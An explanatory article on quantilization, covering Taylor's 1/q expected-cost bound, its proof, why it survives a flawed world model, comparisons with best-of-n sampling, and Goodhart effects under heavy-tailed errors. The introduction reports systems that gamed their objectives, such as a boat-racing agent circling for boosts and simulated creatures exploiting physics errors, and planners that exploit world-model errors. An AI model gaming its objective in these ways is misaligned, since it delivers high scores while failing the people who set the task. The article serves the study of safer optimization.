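# Does a quantilizer's expected-cost bound survive when a flawed world model predicts the outcomes?

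## What is a quantilizer, and what does it use a world model for?

A quantilizer is a decision-making agent that picks at random among the better-scoring options in a trusted collection, whereas a conventional agent picks the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, proposed the idea in a September 2015 forum post (listed in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*) and then in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. If the trusted collection is, say, what human operators would do, the expected harm from the quantilizer is guaranteed to be at most a fixed multiple of that from the operators.

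The scores usually come from a model that predicts what each option would lead to, and such models are wrong in places. Whether the guarantee still holds despite those errors depends on what the designers use the model for.

### Expected utility and the trouble with maximizing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to given ends. The theory needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible consequence, and a probability function, which gives the likelihood of each consequence. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities. *Expected utility agent* gives the example of an action with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 20, a 25% chance of one worth 35 and a 25% chance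 of one worth 45, which has an expected utility of 30.

A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility. This is hard to object to if its estimates are right, but overestimating an action's utility moves that action up the ranking and makes the maximizer more likely to take it. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's workshop paper, gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples from systems that people have built. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners circled in one spot to keep hitting a boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to learn to swim or walk drew free energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions.

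The boat went wrong because its utility function left out something the designers wanted. The swimmers had a reasonable utility function, but the physics used to compute their scores was false.

Taylor's stock-market example is about a bad utility function, but the predictor can also be bad. For an AI system, the predictor is a world model, which predicts what will happen if an agent carries out a given action, plan or policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation). *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, defines a world model by its function, whatever its architecture. Given a history of interaction and a candidate sequence of actions, the model predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve. Many current world models are neural networks that have learned from recorded transitions between states, but a simulator that engineers wrote by hand can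 make the same kind of prediction. The argument about quantilizers doesn't depend on how the predictions are produced.

Researchers who plan with learned world models have known for years that a strong optimizer finds the places where the model is wrong. *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) warned that an optimizer may find actions that earn high rewards in a region where the model is invalid but fail in the real environment. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation and describes it as the central vulnerability of learning inside a model.

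Recent measurements suggest that searching longer for a plan in a learned world model often, but not always, makes the plan worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on world models that other groups had released. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end nearest the goal, draws 300 more from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Its plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, although the predicted distance from the goal had kept shrinking. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved in seven cases, and on 8% or less in the other six.

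Experiments can sometimes show that a planner's predictions, rather than its goal, are at fault. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a planner's score on simulated robot-arm tasks using both the outcomes its model predicted and the actual outcomes. The score separated successes from failures well on actual outcomes (0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but barely better than chance on predicted ones (0.54). Errors in the utility function do similar damage. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), searching harder with a learned scorer reduced true return on all but one task, while searching harder with a perfect scorer maintained or improved it on all but one.

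### Taylor's definition

Taylor kept the scores and changed the rule for choosing an action. Her agent needs a number q, greater than 0 and at most 1, and a trusted base distribution over actions, written γ. In MIRI's example, γ weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Û(a) is the predicted utility of an action a, meaning its expected value according to the world model, and U(a) is its true utility, meaning its expected value in the world. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions from highest to lowest Û, takes actions from the top until their total probability under γ reaches q, and draws one of them at random, in proportion to γ. If γ describes human actions, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore draws from the top 10% of them by probability, as ranked by the world model.

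The top tenth is measured by probability, not by the number of actions, so it can consist of a single very common action or more than a thousand very rare ones.

To write this as a formula, let H(a) be the total base probability of all actions that score strictly higher than a, and let T(a) be the total base probability of all actions that score exactly the same as a, including a itself. The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer takes action a is then:

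- Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if H(a) + T(a) ≤ q
- Q(a) = 0, if H(a) ≥ q
- Q(a) = (γ(a)/T(a)) × (q − H(a))/q, otherwise

The last line deals with ties that straddle the threshold. Suppose action A has base probability 5% and the best score, B (5%) and C (15%) tie for second, and D (75%) comes last. With q = 0.1, A gets probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. B and C share the remaining 0.5 in proportion to their base probabilities, so B gets 0.125, C gets 0.375, and D gets nothing. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also divides ties in proportion to the base distribution. Carey, following Taylor's 2016 paper, instead puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, so if B is placed above C, B gets the whole remaining 0.5.

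The two conventions differ in which tied action the agent is likely to take, which could matter when a crude model gives many actions the same score. Both satisfy the probability cap Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, which the guarantee depends on. The cap means that the quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under γ.

At q = 1 the threshold excludes no actions, so the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest predicted utility among those with nonzero probability under γ. It is then nearly a maximizer, except that an unrestricted maximizer may also take actions that no human operator would.

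The random draw matters as much as the human-like actions do. Carey points out that if an agent instead adds a bonus for human-likeness to the score and takes the best action, that one action may carry all the hidden harm, so the agent's losses have no limit. Mishra and colleagues train a second network to generate action sequences like those in the training data, and their planner searches only these for the best one. Carey describes this planner as an independent rediscovery of quantilization, which seems generous, because nothing caps the probability of the sequence it picks.

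### What the bound promises

Let the cost c(a) be the expected harm of action a in the world. It is never negative, and the agent does not know it. The base cost is the expected cost of an action drawn from γ. Taylor showed that the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the base cost. In MIRI's examples, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost of at most 10 times the base cost, and for one that draws from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Taylor also showed that no strategy that guarantees the same bound has a higher predicted utility than the quantilizer.

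A quantilizer is unlikely to pick a harmful plan that is rare under γ, even if the plan scores well. MIRI imagines an AI system with the task of curing cancer and a plan that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. A faulty score might rank that plan first, but if its probability under γ is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it with probability at most one in ten thousand. The method does not check whether a plan is harmful, so the protection depends on a sensible choice of γ, as MIRI acknowledges. If harmful actions are common under γ, the quantilizer gives little protection.

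### A reservoir and three jobs for its simulator

Suppose a planner must schedule a season's water releases from a reservoir. Human operators would be equally likely to choose any of 10,000 schedules, so γ gives each a probability of 1/10,000. The planner ranks the schedules with a simulator that has no equation for riverbank collapse. Twenty of the schedules would each cause a collapse, with a loss of 100, and the rest would do no harm. The base cost is therefore 20/10,000 × 100 = 0.2. Suppose also that the simulator scores those twenty schedules highest.

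The last assumption is pessimistic but plausible, because the releases that undermine a bank could well be the ones that produce the most electricity in a simulation where the river's banks never move.

Whether the 1/q bound holds for this planner depends on which of three roles the simulator has.

**Ranking actions.** The simulator predicts a utility for each schedule, and the quantilizer uses these predictions only to rank the schedules. Taylor's definition requires no other use of the simulator. The bound holds even for a ranking as bad as this one, so the expected cost is still at most 1/q times the base cost. A bad ranking can reduce the benefit, though, because a schedule with a high predicted utility may have a low true utility.

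**Estimating the harm of the base distribution.** The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so it is not much use in deciding whether to switch the planner on unless that harm can be estimated. Carey assumes that the hidden loss, averaged over the base distribution, is at most k. If the hidden part of the utility can only be a loss, a quantilizer's true utility is on average at least its predicted utility minus k/q. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to hope that k is small. Teachers may forget to write some possible failures into the goal, but they should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves.

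A designer also needs a figure for k to choose q, because a smaller q raises both the predicted utility of the sampled action and the loss k/q that the guarantee allows.

The operators could estimate the base cost from their own records if those go back far enough, but at one collapse in 500 draws, a few decades of seasons would probably show none. If they instead ran the 10,000 schedules through this simulator and added up the damage, they would get a base cost of zero. The bound, 1/q times the base cost, would then be zero for every q. That is correct for the simulated river but false for the real one, where the base cost is 0.2. The error comes from using the simulator to estimate the base cost and has nothing to do with how the quantilizer chooses.

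**Predicting which states a policy will reach.** So far, one action has been a schedule for the whole season. Suppose the planner instead chooses a release each week. Each release changes the water level from which the next decision starts, so a run of fairly ordinary choices can bring the reservoir to a level the operators have seldom seen. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a cap on each week's choice is much weaker than a cap on the whole season. A designer may therefore want to limit the planner's state occupancy, the share of time its policy spends in each state of the environment, to some multiple of the operators' own. The designer can estimate the operators' occupancy from past logs, but has to use the simulator to estimate it for a policy that nobody has run. If the simulator is wrong about how fast the reservoir fills, a policy can stay within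 the limit in every simulated season and still exceed it on the real river.

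## Does the bound need the model's predictions to be right?

The bound holds no matter how wrong the predictions are, as long as the quantilizer uses them only to rank actions. The proof is short, and going through it line by line shows the few things it depends on.

### The proof

Every action satisfies the probability cap, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Actions that fit wholly inside the top fraction get exactly γ(a)/q, and actions below the threshold get zero. Tied actions that straddle the threshold get (γ(a)/T(a)) × (q − H(a))/q, where T(a) is the tied group's total probability and q − H(a) is the room left in the top fraction. Since the group doesn't fit in that room, T(a) is larger than q − H(a), so each tied action gets less than γ(a)/q.

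The cap also holds under Carey's convention for ties, in which a single boundary action gets the leftover probability. The actions ranked at or above the boundary action have a total base probability of at least q, so the leftover probability can't exceed the boundary action's γ(a)/q.

The rest is multiplication and addition:

1. Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, for every action a
2. Q(a) × c(a) ≤ γ(a) × c(a)/q, for every action a, because c(a) is never negative
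3. Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a), adding up over all actions

The left side of the third line is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base cost.

None of these lines uses predicted utility. It determines which actions are in the top fraction, but Q satisfies line 1 however the actions are ranked. The cost c can be any non-negative function of the action, including the harm done in the real world, even harm that the designers never thought of and the world model cannot represent.

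The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the ranking. Suppose someone knows which twenty reservoir schedules collapse a riverbank and wants to do as much damage as possible. Their best move is to rank those twenty first, as the faulty simulator did by accident. With q = 0.1, the top fraction contains 1,000 schedules, so the chance of drawing a bad one is 2% and the expected cost is 2, ten times the base cost of 0.2. With q = 0.01, the chance is 20% and the expected cost is 20, a hundred times the base cost. Both expected costs equal the bound, and no other ranking could raise them.

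When q is very small, the limit is uninformative. At q = 0.001, the top fraction contains just ten schedules, all of them bad, so the expected cost is 100. The limit is 200, but no schedule costs more than 100.

A better ranking would keep the expected cost well below the bound. If the simulator's scores were unrelated to riverbanks, the expected cost would stay at about 0.2, and if they ranked the twenty bad schedules last, it would be zero at either q = 0.1 or q = 0.01. Accurate predictions can therefore make a quantilizer safer than the bound guarantees, but the bound holds without them.

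The same proof limits the probability of any event that depends on the action. If c(a) is the chance that action a causes a collapse, then by line 3, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 1/q times the operators' chance, even if nobody knows which schedules are dangerous.

### Taylor's converse and what "optimal" means

Taylor also proved the converse, that an agent must satisfy the probability cap if its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function. Suppose the agent took some action a* with probability greater than γ(a*)/q. Under the cost function that equals 1 for a* and 0 for every other action, the base cost is γ(a*) and the agent's expected cost is its probability of taking a*, which is more than γ(a*)/q, so the bound fails. If γ(a*) is zero, the base cost is zero and the agent's expected cost exceeds every multiple of it.

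Only one cost function is the true one, but the designers don't know which, so they need a bound that covers all of them. If they knew, for example, that a certain class of actions was harmless, they could rule out some cost functions and safely let the agent exceed the cap on those actions.

The optimality result follows from the cap of γ(a)/q on each action's probability. To maximize predicted utility, the agent should give the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then do the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The result is a q-quantilizer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends the idea to sequential decisions, frames this problem as maximizing expected utility under a constraint on an unknown cost, when all that is known about the cost is a limit on its average under a reference distribution.

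"Optimal" here means optimal by predicted utility. Suppose a second reservoir simulator did include riverbank collapse. A quantilizer that used it would obey the same bound and would probably do better on the real river. Both quantilizers would still be optimal in the theorem's sense, each by its own simulator's scores.

Carey does give a result about true utility, but it assumes that the scores leave out only losses and that these losses average at most k under the base distribution. A quantilizer then offers the best guarantee available. For any other strategy, the hidden losses could be distributed so that its true utility is no higher than some quantilizer guarantees. In the worst case, all of the loss falls on the action whose probability the strategy has raised the most. Another strategy could still do better on the losses that actually occur, because the result compares only worst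 cases.

### Taking the best of n draws

To find the exact top tenth of the base distribution, an agent would have to score every action γ could produce. That is feasible for 10,000 schedules but not for all the plans a person might write down. The agent could instead draw n actions from γ, score them and take the best, which takes less computation. Developers of language models call this best-of-n sampling, and they use a separate model to score the responses.

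Choosing the best of n draws also caps each action's probability. The agent can take action a only if a is among the draws. Each draw produces a with probability γ(a), so the chance that a is among them is at most n × γ(a). The expected cost is therefore at most n times the base cost, with n replacing 1/q in the bound. The argument doesn't use the scores, so it would hold even if an adversary saw all n draws before choosing among them.

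*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities. Let F(a) be the share of base probability on actions that score no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the share on actions that score strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, the best of n draws is a with probability F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ. For the top-scoring action, this is 1 − (1 − γ(a))ⁿ, which is close to n × γ(a) if the action is rare and well below it if the action is common. In the paper's simplest example, which has two equally likely outcomes, the better one is selected with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its probability never more than doubles, however large n gets.

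A 0.1-quantilizer and the best of 10 draws have the same cap, but only the quantilizer has a sharp threshold. It makes everything in the top tenth 10 times as likely and drops the rest. If individual actions are rare, the best of 10 makes those at the very top about 10 times as likely, those at the 90th percentile about 3.9 times as likely, and those at the median about one fiftieth as likely. The quantilizer is optimal for its cap, so it scores somewhat better. Its action outscores a fresh draw from γ 95% of the time if ties are negligible, whereas Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n does so at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or about 91% for n = 10. With the faulty reservoir simulator, their expected costs are nearly the same, at 1.98 for the best of 10 and 2 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

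*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely best-of-n sampling can match an agent with a given cap. One measure it uses is the quantity that Taylor's cap limits, the highest ratio of an agent's probability for a response to the base model's. This ratio is at most 1/q for a q-quantilizer. If n is at least 1/q, the true utility of the highest-scoring of n draws falls short of the quantilizer's by at most a constant times (R × exp(−nq) + √(n × ε²)). Here R is the highest possible utility, with zero as the lowest, and ε² is the average squared error of the scores over draws from the base model.

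The first term arises because the n draws may not include anything good enough, and it shrinks quickly once n is a few times 1/q. The second term follows from the same argument as the cost bound. Squared error is a non-negative function of the action, so its average over the selected actions is at most n times its average over base draws. This term grows with n, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at about the same rate.

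Using more computation in best-of-n sampling therefore loosens the cap. Huang and colleagues point out that raising n finds better responses but moves the agent further from the base model. An agent can instead draw N actions and pick at random among the m that score highest. Its probability of taking a is the expected number of copies of a among those m, divided by m, which is at most N × γ(a)/m. Raising N and m in proportion therefore leaves the cap unchanged. For example, drawing 1,000 actions and picking at random from the best 100 gives the same cap as taking the best of 10. Drawing 10,000 and picking from the best 1,000 also gives that cap, and it locates the top tenth more accurately.

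Language-model developers often use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, to limit how far a model drifts from its base model. It is the logarithm of how many times more often the new model gives a response than the base model does, averaged over the new model's responses. Beirami and colleagues prove that the usual formula for best-of-n sampling, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit on the KL divergence rather than its exact value.

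A limit on this average can't replace the cap. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.19 for the better of two draws. Suppose instead that an agent follows γ 99% of the time and otherwise takes one particular action that has a base probability of one in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, but it is roughly 10,000 times as likely to take that action. If that action is the only harmful one, the expected cost rises by the same factor, whereas taking the better of two draws could at most double it.

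### Why the choice has to be random

Suppose an agent correctly works out the top tenth of the reservoir schedules, then always takes the first one on the list. It stays within the top tenth, and the operators might have chosen any schedule it considers. But with the faulty simulator, this choice collapses a bank every time, at a cost of 100, which is 500 times the base cost. The agent has given a probability of 1 to a schedule whose base probability was 1/10,000, exceeding a 0.1-quantilizer's cap by a factor of 1,000.

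The problem gets worse as the options become more finely divided. If releases can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact schedule has a base probability of zero, and an agent that settles on one has no limit on its expected cost. *When to use quantilization* extends this objection to schemes that alternate between imitating people and optimizing, since these can also settle on one action. A quantilizer still works in this case because the cap applies to ranges of schedules instead of single ones.

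For the same reason, a score threshold alone isn't enough. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means choosing an action that meets a minimum standard. A satisficer may take any action that passes, including the most harmful one. MIRI discusses the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer and hand its decisions over to it, since maximizing is a very effective way to pass a threshold. It replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very improbable under the base distribution γ. The cap makes delegation unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since delegation by a 0.01-quantilizer can be up to 100 times as likely as it is under γ.

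Best-of-n sampling may look like an exception, since it always takes the highest score. Its randomness comes earlier, when it draws the n candidates.

### The conditions that the proof uses

The proof doesn't require an accurate world model, but it does require three other things.

**The actions must be drawn from γ.** Line 1 compares the agent's probabilities with those of the base distribution, so the candidates have to come from the distribution whose cost appears on the right-hand side. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the top-ranked human demonstrations and noted that the guarantee applies to Q itself, which a trained network only approximates. A network that learns γ by imitating the operators can likewise produce some actions more often than they do.

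**The cost must never be negative.** Multiplying line 1 by a negative cost would reverse the inequality. Carey calculates that if the scores can also miss benefits of up to b, the bound on hidden loss rises from k/q to k/q + b × (1 − q)/q, or from 10k to 10k + 9b at q = 0.1. The bound rises because large harms and large benefits can cancel out to a small average loss under γ, and the quantilizer could select the harms without the benefits.

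Designers can meet the condition by defining cost as how much worse an action turns out than doing nothing, or zero if it turns out better. But benefits then don't offset harms, so the base cost can be high even if the operators do well on average. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

**The cost must be the same function of the action, whoever takes it.** Line 3 uses c(a) both for the harm when the quantilizer takes action a (on the left) and for the harm when someone following γ takes it (on the right). For the reservoir, a given release schedule must do the same expected damage whether the planner or an operator picks it. That would be false if the operators made large releases only after inspecting the banks and the planner made them without an inspection. It would also be false if the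 estimate of the base cost came from a simulator or from years with different weather.

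## Does selection favour the plans the model gets wrong?

Selection usually favours plans that the model overrates. Overestimates move plans into the top fraction and underestimates move them out, so a plan drawn from that fraction is more likely to be overrated than one drawn directly from γ. The size of the effect depends on q and on whether the model makes a few large errors or many small ones.

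### A small set of misjudged plans

Let E be the set of plans that the world model misjudges, and γ(E) their total probability under the base distribution. The probability cap limits the chance that the quantilizer picks one of them to at most γ(E)/q. If γ(E) = 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer picks a misjudged plan at most 1% of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 10% of the time. At q = 0.001 the limit reaches 100%, so the cap no longer offers any protection against these plans.

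A maximizer has no such limit. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that for any share of outcomes, however small, there is a score that differs noticeably from true value on no more than that share and still leads a powerful enough maximizer to the worst outcome. They build such a score by adding a thin spike to the true values at the worst outcome, which gives that outcome the top score. They note that the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one like it.

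In one of their examples, two trains approach a junction with two switches. The agent's scores are right for three of the four switch settings, but it gives the highest score to the one that makes the trains crash. A maximizer causes the crash every time. If γ gives the four settings equal probability, a 0.5-quantilizer causes it half the time, twice as often as someone setting the switches at random.

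The misjudged region can also arise without anyone designing it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, fit a straight line to an outcome that isn't quite straight. To put numbers on their example, suppose a treatment's strength ranges from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily to 100 at a strength of 0.99, then falls to zero at full strength. With unlimited data, the best-fitting line through the origin has a root-mean-square error of only about 6 points, but it predicts 99.5 at full strength. A maximizer therefore chooses full strength and gets zero. More data wouldn't help, because the error comes from the shape of the model and not from noise.

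A 0.1-quantilizer with a uniform base distribution would draw a strength between 0.9 and 1. One draw in ten would land in the misjudged last hundredth, and the average outcome would be about 91, compared with 50 for a random strength. At q = 0.01, every draw would land there and the average would fall to 50. At q = 0.001, the average would be 5. The quantilizer does well here as long as q is well above γ(E).

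### The reservoir at different values of q

In the reservoir example, the simulator misjudges 20 of the 10,000 schedules, so γ(E) is 0.002, and the base cost is 0.2. The table gives a quantilizer's expected cost under three assumptions about how the simulator scores those 20 schedules. In the middle case, scores follow a normal distribution, and the simulator's error raises the score of each of the 20 by one standard deviation.

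| q | Schedules in the top fraction | Bound on expected cost | Cost if the bad schedules rank first | Cost if their scores are one standard deviation too high | Cost if scores are unrelated to riverbanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

If the bad schedules rank first, the cost equals the bound until q falls to 0.002, when the top fraction is exactly those twenty schedules. In general, the bound is uninformative when q is at or below the ratio of the base cost to the largest possible cost, here 0.2/100 = 0.002.

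An error of one standard deviation raises the expected cost much less. Each bad schedule then has a 39% chance of making the top tenth, instead of 10%, so the expected cost is about four times the base cost, while the bound is ten times. At q = 0.001, the expected cost is about 18 times the base cost, and the bound is a thousand times. Selection still favours the bad schedules, but most schedules in the top fraction are harmless ones that scored well for other reasons.

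If the scores are unrelated to riverbanks, the cost of 0.2 is an average over the rankings that such a simulator might produce. With q = 0.001, there is roughly a 98% chance that none of the top ten schedules is bad and about a 2% chance that one is, in which case the expected cost is 10. A designer's particular simulator produces one of these rankings, and the designer doesn't know which.

### Errors spread over every plan

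So far the model has been badly wrong about a few plans and roughly right about the rest. A real model is likely to be slightly wrong about every plan, and selection still favours the overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If a decision-maker ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the highest-ranked one, that option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

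Their simplest example, which the reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options, each worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. It weakens more slowly than the original paper reported, because its simulation contained a mistake. According to the correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), the expected disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, not 0.22 as first reported. The decision-maker then picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

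For a quantilizer, the average error can be calculated exactly if the errors are normal. Write predicted utility as Û = U + ε, where ε is the model's error. Suppose that under γ, U and ε are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations σ_U and σ_ε, and that ε has a mean of zero. The calculation has three steps:

1. The standard deviation of Û is s = √(σ_U² + σ_ε²).
2. The top fraction q contains the plans that score more than z_q standard deviations above the mean. Their average score is s × φ(z_q)/q above the mean, where φ(z_q) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff.
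3. For a plan with a given score, the expected error is a share σ_ε²/s² of the amount by which the score exceeds the mean.

Multiplying the last two results gives the mean error among the selected plans:

mean error = (σ_ε²/√(σ_U² + σ_ε²)) × φ(z_q)/q

If both standard deviations are 1, the mean error is 1.24 at q = 0.1, 1.88 at q = 0.01 and 2.38 at q = 0.001. A random draw from γ has a mean error of zero, so selection favours overestimates. But reducing q from 0.1 to 0.001 loosens the probability cap by a factor of 100, while the mean error less than doubles. It grows slowly because, with normal errors, overestimates quickly become rarer as they get larger.

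A more accurate model reduces the mean error more than a larger q does. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the mean error at q = 0.01 falls from 1.88 to 0.60. Keeping the standard deviation at 1 and raising q to 0.1 only reduces it to 1.24. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the mean error at q = 0.01 is 4.77.

In this model, each plan's score above the mean splits in fixed proportions between true utility and error. If the two have equal standard deviations, half of that excess is true utility at every q. True utility therefore keeps rising as q falls, but more slowly than the scores do.

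The same calculation applies to agents that take the highest-scoring of N plans. Jia and colleagues write the predicted score of a robot-arm plan as its score on the real outcome plus a prediction error. If the plans hardly differ in reality and the errors are independent and normal, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This gap also grows slowly with N. They add that an error shared by all the plans doesn't affect the choice. A reservoir simulator that overstates the output of every schedule by the same amount still ranks the schedules correctly.

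Errors that only some plans share are more dangerous. If a simulator is wrong about one riverbank, the schedules that put pressure on that bank may all rise in the ranking together, and they then behave like the set E.

The normal model predicted the results well in one test outside planning. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, producing four candidates each time. They picked the candidate that scored best on a small set of test questions, then measured its advantage over the average candidate on other questions. With 16 questions in the small set, the advantage on the other questions was between 1% and 51% of the advantage on the small set, depending on the model and task. The normal formula predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings. It overestimated the ratio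 where the true effects of the rewrites were heavy-tailed, with extreme values more common than in a normal distribution.

### When a few errors are very large

The effect of selection depends on how often a model makes very large errors, as well as on the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose true utility has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and two models predict it. The first has normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.32. The second is exactly right about 999 plans in a thousand and overrates the other, an ordinary plan, by 10. Its errors also have a standard deviation of 0.32, and both models' predictions have a correlation of about 0.95 with true utility.

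| q | True utility, normal errors | Mean error, normal errors | True utility, rare large errors | Mean error, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 2.54 | 0.25 | 2.43 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.21 | 0.32 | 0 | 10 |

At q = 0.1, the model with rare large errors does slightly better than the other model. At q = 0.001, its top fraction consists entirely of plans it overrates, and their true utility is no better than that of a random draw from γ. Their average predicted utility is 10, which the designers might mistake for a great success.

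The same thing happens with heavy-tailed errors in general. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy tail as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is most likely because one of them is extreme, rather than because both are fairly large. So a plan with a very high score probably has an enormous error and an ordinary true utility. With normally distributed errors, a very high score is more likely to come from a good plan that the model also overrates somewhat.

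Kwa and colleagues prove two results about an agent that picks at random among all options above a score threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q equals the share of the base distribution above that threshold. If the score's error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility does, the average true utility of the selected options falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true utility has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

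Between these cases, true utility can rise before it falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the effect of selecting only the top share of options by an imperfect measure. When the true value lay between 0 and 1 and the errors followed a power law, stricter selection first improved the true value, then reduced it to the average without selection. They suggest a rule of thumb in which the strictest safe selection depends on the correlation between the measure and the true value. For a correlation of 0.9, it is the top 49%, and for 0.99, it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

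A designer who followed this rule would hardly ever use a q below 0.1, but the rule is often too strict. In the table above, the correlation is only 0.95, yet true utility is still higher at q = 0.01 than at q = 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give an example in which true value follows a power law as well, and selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million. A designer therefore can't tell which q is safe from a high correlation alone. The tails matter more, and they are hard to estimate because extreme errors are rare in samples.

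The few direct measurements of tails are mildly reassuring, but they come from a different kind of predictor. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a language reward model, which predicts human ratings, gave to 16,000 generated texts were close to normally distributed. This suggests that the model's errors are light-tailed too. They caution that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future predictors may have them.

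According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, systems that change their own surroundings are one plausible source of such errors. They simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shift a user's stated taste. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the designers' predicted scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores. But the version with the highest predicted score had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539.

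The theorem about heavy tails and the normal formula both assume that the error is independent of true utility. This assumption is false for the reservoir, where the simulator overrates certain schedules because it leaves out what makes them harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of dependence in which the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The errors in their case average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but worse options have errors with heavier tails.

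When the error depends on the true value, a lighter-tailed error isn't always safer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. In that case, the true value of the selected options falls towards zero, and falls faster if the error's tail is lighter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that the same reasoning about tails applies whether the discrepancy comes from a badly chosen objective or from estimation error.

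None of these results conflicts with Taylor's bound. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, true value is never above zero and averages −1 under the base distribution. If cost is how far true value falls below zero, the expected cost under the base distribution is 1, so a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q. The losses grow without limit only because q shrinks towards zero.

### When the whole top fraction is costly

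Drawing at random protects against a bad plan only if the top fraction q also contains better plans. If q is too small, there may be none, as in the reservoir example at q = 0.002. At q = 0.1, 98% of draws are harmless even if the model ranks every harmful plan at the top.

If q is too large, the quantilizer will often choose mediocre plans. With normally distributed scores, the average plan in the top tenth scores 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but the average plan in the top half scores only 0.80 above. A q that is too small also fails, so finding the best q requires at least a rough idea of γ(E), the share of plans that the model misjudges.

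To avoid mediocre plans, a designer might have the agent choose at random among all plans that score within, say, 5% of the best one. This rule gives up the probability cap, because these plans may have a tiny total probability under γ. If the faulty simulator scores the twenty bad schedules well above the rest, the agent picks one of those twenty every time, at a cost of 100.

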